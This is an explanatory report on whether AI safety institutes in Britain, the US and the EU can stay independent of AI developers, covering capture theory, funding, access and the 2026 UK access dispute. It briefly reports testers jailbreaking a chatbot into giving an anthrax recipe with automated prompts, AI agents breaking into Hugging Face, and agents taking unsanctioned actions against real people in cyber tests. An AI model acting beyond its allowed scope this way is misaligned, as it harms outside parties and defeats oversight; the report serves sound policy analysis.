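# Can government-linked AI safety institutes be independent of the AI industry?

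## What AI safety institutes do and what independence means

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without the power to order changes. Britain founded the first in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

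AI safety institutes work mostly on models they do not own. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable systems. To examine one of these systems before its public release, an institute needs access to it, some cooperation from the developer, and staff who understand how such systems work. These needs raise doubts about the institutes' independence, which here means the ability to reach and publish findings that a developer dislikes.

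### From Bletchley to an international network

The first institutes came out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but in both Britain and the United States a deal with AI companies came before the institute. Kore and Dhawan trace the British body to a government taskforce of April 2023 in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. They credit its early momentum to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, whom the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised access to models before release.

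The United States followed much the same sequence, according to *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025). Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The Biden administration first negotiated with the companies over voluntary access, under which a company chooses whether, when and how far outsiders may test its model. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced at Bletchley an institute that would design and run the tests. Reich doubts that the negotiation was hard, because the companies gained from it. They could say that they were not grading their own homework, and they had some protection if a disaster ever led to lawsuits.

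Japan followed in early 2024, and Canada, India, Germany and Brazil belong to a second wave. Governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 with ten founding members, including the European Union.

The work itself has changed less than the names on the door. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the British body three functions: to evaluate advanced models, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Evaluation covered four areas:

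- help that a model might give to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of the model's safeguards
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

Much of this is pre-deployment testing, or testing a model before its public release. The methods include automated question sets, red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), and trials of how much a model helps a person with a harmful task.

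The institutes also advise ministers, which is the less visible half of their job. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), which took that name in February 2025, wrote a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published it the next day.

Institutes also help write standards. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body, meaning an organisation that writes the technical rules or tests others use to judge a product. The British institute has no such formal role, but it gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it. A widely used tool can become the standard way to test models even if no committee has voted on it.

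### Why "oversee" is usually too strong a word

Most of these institutes do not oversee the AI industry, though people often say they do. A regulator is a public body that can require, forbid or punish what firms do, and the British government stated at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. It still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

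The American center is in the same position. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which reorganised it in June 2025, made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tasked it with reaching voluntary agreements with developers. Reich recalls that people inside the earlier institute worried the public would take its narrow tests as an official finding that the whole model was safe. He and his colleagues kept repeating that they were not a certification agency.

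The tests still have some use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But an institute of this kind works by persuasion. It reports its findings to the developer, and perhaps to ministers and the public, and somebody else decides what to do.

| Body | Host | Legal powers over developers | Budget or size | Route to models |
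|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, since a reorganisation in July 2026 | None | £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None in its 2025 mandate | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
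| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | Can demand access by law |

The British base budget figure comes from the AI Security Institute's own website, and the figure for the extra money comes from The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

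### The exception: the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The providers' duties began in August 2025. But the European Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

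Article 91 of the Act now lets the Commission send a provider a binding request for documents and information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to correct a fault, and Article 101 covers fines. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. National authorities handle most enforcement for AI systems that other firms build on top of these models.

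The office took the first step within a month. On 29 August it sent one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, reportedly to developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to go further. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The British institute, which has no powers, claims more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But its right to ask questions is useful only if it knows what to ask. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems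 of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Capture and three things that resemble it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public body that oversees it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. The idea comes from the study of regulators, but an industry could in principle also influence an institute that gives no orders, by affecting which risks it looks for, how thoroughly it looks and what it publishes.

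Critics use the word loosely, and three other things often pass for capture.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision by an official, who remains free to refuse. In 2026, OpenAI lobbied American policymakers to give the government's testing center more money and support. That would become something worse only if the center softened its tests in return.

An institute and a company can honestly agree when they look at the same evidence and draw the same conclusion. If both judge that a model gives little help to someone trying to build a bomb, the finding will please the company but may still be right. A test of independence that counted only findings unfavorable to companies would reward bias against them.

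Incompetent testing can favour the industry even if nobody intends it to. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gives an example in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a longer printing of the Associated Press report. If testers ask an AI agent to book a flight and check only whether the booking went through, they will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way. An institute with tests like that would clear bad models without any influence from their developers.

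A decision reflects capture if the body would have decided differently had the industry's interest pointed the other way. Nobody can rerun the decision to check, so observers usually look for a pattern in the body's errors. In theory, a captured body should err in the industry's favour, while a merely incompetent one should err in both directions. This pattern is weak evidence in AI testing because crude tests tend to miss real dangers more often than they report false ones, so incompetence also tends to favour the industry. Motives are even harder to establish from outside.

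### The six ties

Independence is easier to assess by looking at the six points where a body depends on someone who might want to influence it. At each point, it can depend on the industry or on politicians.

- Funding is the question of who pays and whether the payer can stop. A house surveyor who lives on fees from the seller's estate agent has a reason to go easy on the damp. Governments pay for the British and American institutes, but not always for everyone in them: Stanford paid Reich's salary while he worked for the US institute, which American law allows.
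- Access means the ability to see the thing under examination. A hygiene inspector who can enter a kitchen only at the chef's invitation will mostly see clean kitchens.
- Staffing covers where people worked before and where they hope to work next. Think of a driving examiner who used to teach at the local driving school and would like to go back. The British institute's chief technology officer once led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director bring experience from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. That proves no bias, and it is hard to see where else a government would find such people.
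- Choice of tests decides what a body can discover at all. A pupil who sets her own exam questions will probably pass.
- Publication is control over whether a finding comes out, when, and in what words. A seller who commissions a survey of his own house can leave it in a drawer. The American center stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why.
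- Appointment and removal of leaders is the bluntest tie. Nobody would trust a referee whom the home club could replace at half-time. In April 2026 the American center got a new director and lost him within days.

An institute can depend on different organizations for different things. The British institute gets its money from the state and its models from AI companies, so a full account of its independence has to cover both relationships.

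### Independence from the industry and from the government

A body can be free of the companies and still answer closely to politicians, or the reverse.

The EU AI Office has the first kind of freedom, because a developer cannot lawfully shut it out or stop its funds. But it belongs to the European Commission, the EU's political executive, and its decisions have diplomatic consequences. In the summer of 2026 the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The officials who consider the first fine under the AI Act work for the politicians who would have to handle the US response.

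Private evaluation firms, by contrast, are outside government, and no minister has to approve what they write. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted using such firms to vet their safety practices, but the companies can also limit what an evaluator sees or drop the evaluation.

The two kinds of dependence can reinforce each other. In the autumn of 2026, officials at the American center were asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference in itself. Others fear that the White House would alter or mute findings in deference to technology companies, giving the industry influence over the center through the government. But a center close to the president might also gain standing and perhaps a larger budget.

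A government can also put pressure on another country's institute through the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. The British government had no say in the request, and its institute could not legally require the developers to provide the models.

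Britain has a milder version of the problem. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced a government reorganisation that moved the institute into the Cabinet Office and put the department in charge of AI adoption across the civil service. The department that houses the testers is therefore also responsible for getting officials to use the technology.

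## The case for keeping assessors at a distance, and the case against

Structural distance means separation in law, funding, staffing and governance, so that independence does not rest on the good character of officials. Its supporters reason roughly like this:

1. A few companies have a great deal riding on what an assessor finds, while each member of the public has only a little.
2. Small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with little, so officials hear from them more and come to need them more.
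3. The pressure reaches honest officials too, because it shapes what they know and whose opinion they value.
4. Outsiders can seldom prove that it changed a particular decision, so the threat of exposure is weak.
5. An assessor therefore needs to be separate from the industry before any dispute arises.

Opponents of keeping assessors at a distance accept most of this argument. But the companies also have the knowledge, the models and many of the people that an assessor needs, so an assessor kept at a distance may be honest and still find nothing.

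### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries try to get from the state. The state can compel people, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to raise its profits. He wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which also gets most of the benefit.

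Stigler's example of American oil import quotas shows how this can happen in a democracy. He estimated that the quotas cost the country $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to make most people write to their congressman, while the refiners had billions to gain. Stigler thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected the quotas, but voters choose representatives to decide thousands of matters at once and have little reason to study any one of them. ProMarket (2021) recounts that he drew on the economist Mancur Olson's point that more compact groups are better at getting their members to act together.

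Frontier AI fits this pattern well, since a handful of companies can organise easily. It is less obvious what they would want from an institute that cannot fix prices or shut out competitors, but it could still give them a favourable report, stay quiet about an unfavourable one, or design a test that later becomes law.

Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that within about a decade of his article the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, and that it also passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had fought. They add that some officials go into public service because they believe in the work. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 mathematical version of Stigler's theory, regulators seek support from consumers as well as industry, so concentrated interests have an advantage but do not always win.

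Stigler's remedy has held up better than his generalisation. Critics complained that the Interstate Commerce Commission served the railroads it regulated, but Stigler saw no use in preaching to the commissioners. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. The modern case for structural distance is close to this argument.

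### What would count as proof

Stigler also tried to demonstrate capture statistically, and his attempt shows how hard that is. In the early 1930s every American state limited truck weights. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states where the average railroad haul was longer. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short routes, so he concluded that the railroads had pushed for strict limits where trucks threatened them.

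Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter offered in 2013. Sparsely populated states have longer hauls, but they also have fewer people whom heavy trucks could endanger, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have produced the same pattern.

Some of Stigler's other evidence is harder to explain away. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous, but it does let the truck compete with the railroad. A rule that makes sense only if the industry's interest decided it is stronger evidence of industry influence than a general tendency to side with industry. At an AI safety institute, the equivalent might be a test that staff dropped for no technical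 reason shortly after a developer complained about it.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies a demanding standard to claims of regulatory capture. An accuser has to show that the outcome was against the public interest and that industry influence caused it through a specific channel. The standard draws on Carpenter's chapter about detecting and measuring capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with David Moss.

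People disagree about what AI regulation should achieve. When Wei and colleagues asked experts, they got 14 goals, including preventing harm and providing legal certainty. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts safety first may therefore disagree about whether the same lenient decision harmed the public.

### When officials come to share the industry's outlook

Cultural capture is harder still to prove, because the official is sincere. Wei and colleagues take the idea from James Kwak's 2013 work on financial regulators. In Kwak's account, officials may favour the views of people they see as their own kind, know socially, or look up to. A regulator who plays golf every week with the heads of a trade association may slowly pick up their view of what is reasonable without being offered anything.

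A safety institute that recruits from AI companies is an obvious candidate for cultural capture. Its staff may have friends at the companies whose models they test, and may share their assumptions about which risks are serious. But they may also know more than their critics. One of Wei's interviewees remarked that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be due to cultural capture or to the experts' understanding of the subject, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

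Rules against gifts do little to prevent cultural capture, and many of the interviewees thought targeted measures against it were largely hopeless. Wei and colleagues suggest hiring people from varied backgrounds and making officials aware of the problem, which seem sensible but weak. Excluding everyone with an industry background would be a stronger measure, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how the models work.

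### What policy experts see in AI

Wei and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how AI companies influence American policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States with a few in Britain and the EU. They were promised anonymity, and the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

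| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate toward some problems and away from others; setting the default measures of safety | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
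| Status | Deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with comments | 1 |

Surprisingly, the interviewees worried much less about money than about who frames the questions and who holds the facts. One complained that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military over its own statistics. Others pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The interviewees disagreed about the movement of staff between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one as soon as binding rules arrived.

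Agenda-setting and information management matter most for a safety institute because they directly affect which tests it runs and what it can see. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, for example, that companies such as Scale AI, a data and evaluation firm, set or helped to set numerous testing standards at the British and American institutes. Public funding alone would not fix that, because a fully publicly funded institute can still adopt the companies' idea of a good test, particularly if it lacks the staff to devise its own.

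The interviews are weak evidence of actual capture, however. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly for convenience, and the table of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The counts record what informed observers noticed, not how often it changed a decision. Most of the examples concern legislators. The British institute was only about three months old at the time, and no interviewee had a listed role at a safety institute. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and the researchers warn against claiming that it had.

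A larger study has much the same weakness. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most frequent kinds, which fits the interviews. But Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News articles are also a poor source of evidence for the least visible kind of influence, such as a test that nobody ran.

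### The charge that safety testing protects the giants

Rather than soft testing, some critics fear that large companies want demanding safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. This fits Stigler's proposal that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

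In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture, in which powerful organisations use rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, so a company that asks for them can expect their support. The subject is also so technical that few outsiders can judge whether a given rule is necessary.

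The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the resulting alliance to the old story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans increased their illegal sales. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who may be entirely sincere and still help a company with other motives.

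In October 2024, shortly after AI companies asked Congress to write the American institute into law, Paul Winfree, a former White House official under President Trump, criticized the request in National Review. His article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, called it "classic regulatory capture" and warned that the companies could use the institute to stifle competition.

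His main evidence is that the companies supported the institute. This is weak evidence, because they may have wanted a competent tester, a respectable-looking stamp of approval, or a mild alternative to a real regulator. An institute that cannot stop a release also cannot keep a start-up out of the market. His charge would be much stronger if a law made passing the institute's tests a condition of release.

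Only three of Wei's interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, while far more feared that rules would be too weak. One of the three said that developers were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products, a reason that will no longer apply once they do. Another thought that such barriers hardly mattered compared with training runs costing a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies sometimes make them when it suits their interests.

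The charge is still worth taking seriously, because a rule can make people safer and favour large firms at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Lawmakers can reduce the problem in AI by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest models. But then companies have a reason to fight over the threshold. Wei's interviewees described attempts to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

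### Why an assessor might need to be close

Wei and colleagues, despite their worries, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A developer knows how it trained a model, what went wrong in its own tests and how to get the best performance out of the model. An outside tester without this knowledge may fail to get the model to do something and wrongly conclude that it can't.

People with useful knowledge usually also have a stake in how it is used. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave "genuinely helpful information" mixed with points that suited the company. Only a listener who already knows a good deal about the subject can separate the two.

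*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditors on four qualities: independence, resources, competence and access to evidence. A company's own auditors have readily available money, know the product and can see everything, but they serve private interests. Outside auditors hired by the company have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again, a problem that experiments on auditors have also examined. Public bodies are the most independent, but they are slow to hire and spend, and they tend to build expertise only when the public cares about the risk.

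Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft and company accounts. Public bodies were generally more involved where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the safety claims were expensive to check. For advanced AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require looking inside the model. Private evaluators could do much of the rest under public supervision. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their comparison describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the arrangements succeed.

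The strongest argument for closeness concerns staffing. A ban on hiring from AI companies would deprive an institute of much of its expertise, and a long ban on returning to those companies would deter good applicants. Wei and colleagues suggest better pay and working conditions for regulators, which would let a government compete for these people without relying on the companies.

The argument against distance is much weaker for funding, because an institute learns nothing from having a developer pay its bills. A right to publish need not reduce what the institute learns either, if the law guarantees access to models. It might do so when access is voluntary, because a developer can respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. Voluntary access therefore makes other kinds of independence unnecessarily hard to maintain.

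### Letting in a third party

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed admitting public-interest groups as a third party, with full access to the information, so that regulators could keep the benefits of working closely with firms. A regulator could talk to a company every day, but a group with no stake in the company's profits would see the same documents and could object if the regulator was too lenient.

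Letting an outside group see raw AI test results would address the channels of industry influence that Wei's interviewees named most often. Those channels depend on officials hearing one side and outsiders not knowing what the officials heard. The group would notice if the published summary left out the worst results.

Full access is hard to arrange, though. Some results describe how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a government will not give those to every organisation that asks. It could clear a few people from outside groups to see them, but then it would be choosing its own critics. The groups would also need enough technical skill to understand the results, and they may have industry ties of their own. Academic capture came up in 10 of the 17 interviews. As long as access is voluntary, a company could also refuse to let them in.

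### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show how independence and competence interact. Suppose 1,000 models are assessed and 200 of them (20%) have a serious flaw. A competent, independent assessor catches 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It stops 160 flawed models and misses 40. It also flags 40 sound models and passes 760. Of the 800 models that pass, 40 (5%) have a serious flaw.

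Now suppose that somebody suppresses half of the adverse findings, chosen at random, and that the public assumes a model has passed if no problem is reported. Another 80 flawed models then appear to pass, along with 20 sound ones that the assessor had wrongly flagged. Of the 900 models that now appear to have passed, 120 are flawed, or about 13%.

Finally, suppose that nobody can suppress anything, but the assessor has such poor access that it catches only 40% of the flawed models. It passes the other 120 along with 760 sound ones, so about 14% of the models that pass have a flaw.

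| Invented assessor | Flawed models stopped, of 200 | Flawed models passed | Sound models passed | Flawed share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and free | 160 | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| Competent, but half its adverse findings suppressed | 80 | 120 | 780 | about 13% |
| Free, but with poor access | 80 | 120 | 760 | about 14% |
| Poor access and half its adverse findings suppressed | 40 | 160 | 780 | about 17% |

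A warning helps the public only if the assessor both finds the flaw and reports it, so suppression can let through as many flawed models as poor access does. An assessor that detects 80% of flawed models but reports only half of those warns the public about 40% of them, the same share as an assessor with poor access that detects 40% and reports them all.

This is why a government needs to pursue distance and competence together. Take the assessor in the bottom row, which has both problems. If the government only ends the suppression, the assessor stops 40 more flawed models, and the same is true if it only improves access. If it does both, the assessor stops 120 more. Each reform therefore adds twice as much once the other is in place.

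The example is crude, and real suppression might do more or less damage. A company would probably fight hardest against findings that were both correct and serious. If all 100 suppressed findings were correct, about 16% of the passed models would have a flaw instead of 13%. But a developer may quietly fix a flaw that the institute reported in private, in which case the public loses a warning but still gets a safer model.

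The numbers also give a rough way to judge a deal in which a developer might offer deeper access in exchange for a say over what the institute publishes. If the access doubles the share of flaws the institute catches, but the developer's say halves the share of those flaws the institute reports, the public learns of the same number of flawed models as before.

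## The UK AI Security Institute: public money, access by consent

The British institute's most important tie to the AI industry is its need for access to models. The government funds the institute, so no AI company can cut its budget. But the institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could also obstruct access.

The institute is well funded for its field, but its funding gives it no right to see AI models. It received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is more than three times its annual budget, so the money is presumably meant to cover several years.

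### A tester in a department that promotes AI

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also had the job of helping the AI industry grow. The department sometimes covered both jobs in the same press release. In February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the institute's present name and a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. The department argued that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so more people would use it. That works if the tests are reassuring or the developer fixes the faults. A finding that a popular product is unsafe would serve the department's security aim but damage its growth aim.

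Ministers continued to emphasise growth. Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, a letter from the science and business secretaries, praised regulators for putting growth "at the heart of operations". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, described part of the institute's own work as ensuring that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". These statements are poor evidence that anyone softened a test, but testers can see from them what their ministers want.

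The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had a similar double role. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute. The UK government gave her the task of helping Britain "unlock the benefits" of the technology (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). Her two roles made it easier for the institute's findings to reach the prime minister, but they also meant that a senior person responsible for finding faults in AI was helping to promote it.

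The institute moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but this did not fully separate testing AI from promoting it, because Narayan, the AI minister, now works for both the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. Neither the move nor the institute's change of name needed an Act of Parliament, because no Act created the institute or protects its leaders. At the end of 2025 its director was Adam Beaumont, who had been there only a few months. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete. A government that disliked the institute's work could change its purpose, host department or director fairly easily.

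### How a test before release works

The institute relies on developers to offer their models for testing. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised early access to their models, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that this access is voluntary. Each company therefore still decides which models to hand over and how long before release.

The testers then attack the model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused their direct questions, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest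 version of ChatGPT.

The testers then tell the company what they found. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said developers try to fix the problem and then report back. Findings also reach national security agencies and foreign partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

The public is the last to learn what the institute finds, and it doesn't learn everything. For example, the New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that produced the anthrax recipe. The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a successful test can produce a recipe for a weapon, but the agreements also make it hard for staff to say what a published report left out. Mint's columnist writes that staff privately worry about the safety of new systems and that many want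 more government intervention.

The testers themselves may also lack information, because no British law requires developers to tell them how they trained a model. Suppose a model refuses 100 dangerous requests. It may have learned to recognise dangerous requests in general, or its developer may have trained it on very similar questions. The refusals look the same in both cases, but only in the first case is the model likely to refuse new kinds of dangerous request.

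### What the institute has found

The institute's record is the best reason to doubt that the companies have captured it. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In OpenAI's GPT-5, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article by a Google Public Policy Fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis.

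This work is useful, but it is an easy test of independence. OpenAI had little reason to want those weaknesses left in its product, and a private warning saved it some embarrassment. The institute's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos was not a hard test either, because Anthropic had already said that the model was too dangerous for general release. Six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute warned in the report that the model could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

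The institute has also published embarrassing news about itself. Over four days in July 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of the institute's cyber tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute found no resulting harm, but it disclosed that the agents had acted against real people and organisations. The UK government's earlier summary of the institute's work, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, had reported no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model.

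Its letter to the prime minister in November 2026 went further, warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This was a serious warning to give a government that hopes to profit from AI, but it is weaker evidence of independence from the companies, since Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development two months earlier.

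All of these findings came from models the institute could examine. They cannot show whether the institute would publish a damaging report if it expected the developer to withhold the next model in response.

### September and October 2026

Britain had some warning that it might lose access. Earlier in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In July the House of Commons science committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, as MLex reported.

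On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without testing by the British institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although it had given American bodies access. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

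On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete that the institute had been slow to meet his committee. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute, which took almost two months to offer a date, and MPs would be away then. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", Byrne wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). Two days later Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister about Mythos 5.1 in the Commons. The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

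De Zoete made the same defence in a letter to Byrne that month. He wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute spoke with the company daily. He suggested that the institute did not need every model because its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This argument has some merit, because testing one model gives some warning about others with similar abilities. But their safeguards may differ, and the developers decided which models the institute could test.

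On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported two days later that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

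The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, according to a Telegraph article cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan then announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. He warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

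A gap of 17 days matters because a test before release has a deadline. If the request covered the models of 22 September, as ITPro reported, the public had been using them for weeks when access returned. The institute can examine an ordinary commercial model after release, as any customer can, but by then it is too late to fix flaws before the public uses it. The institute could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners could use.

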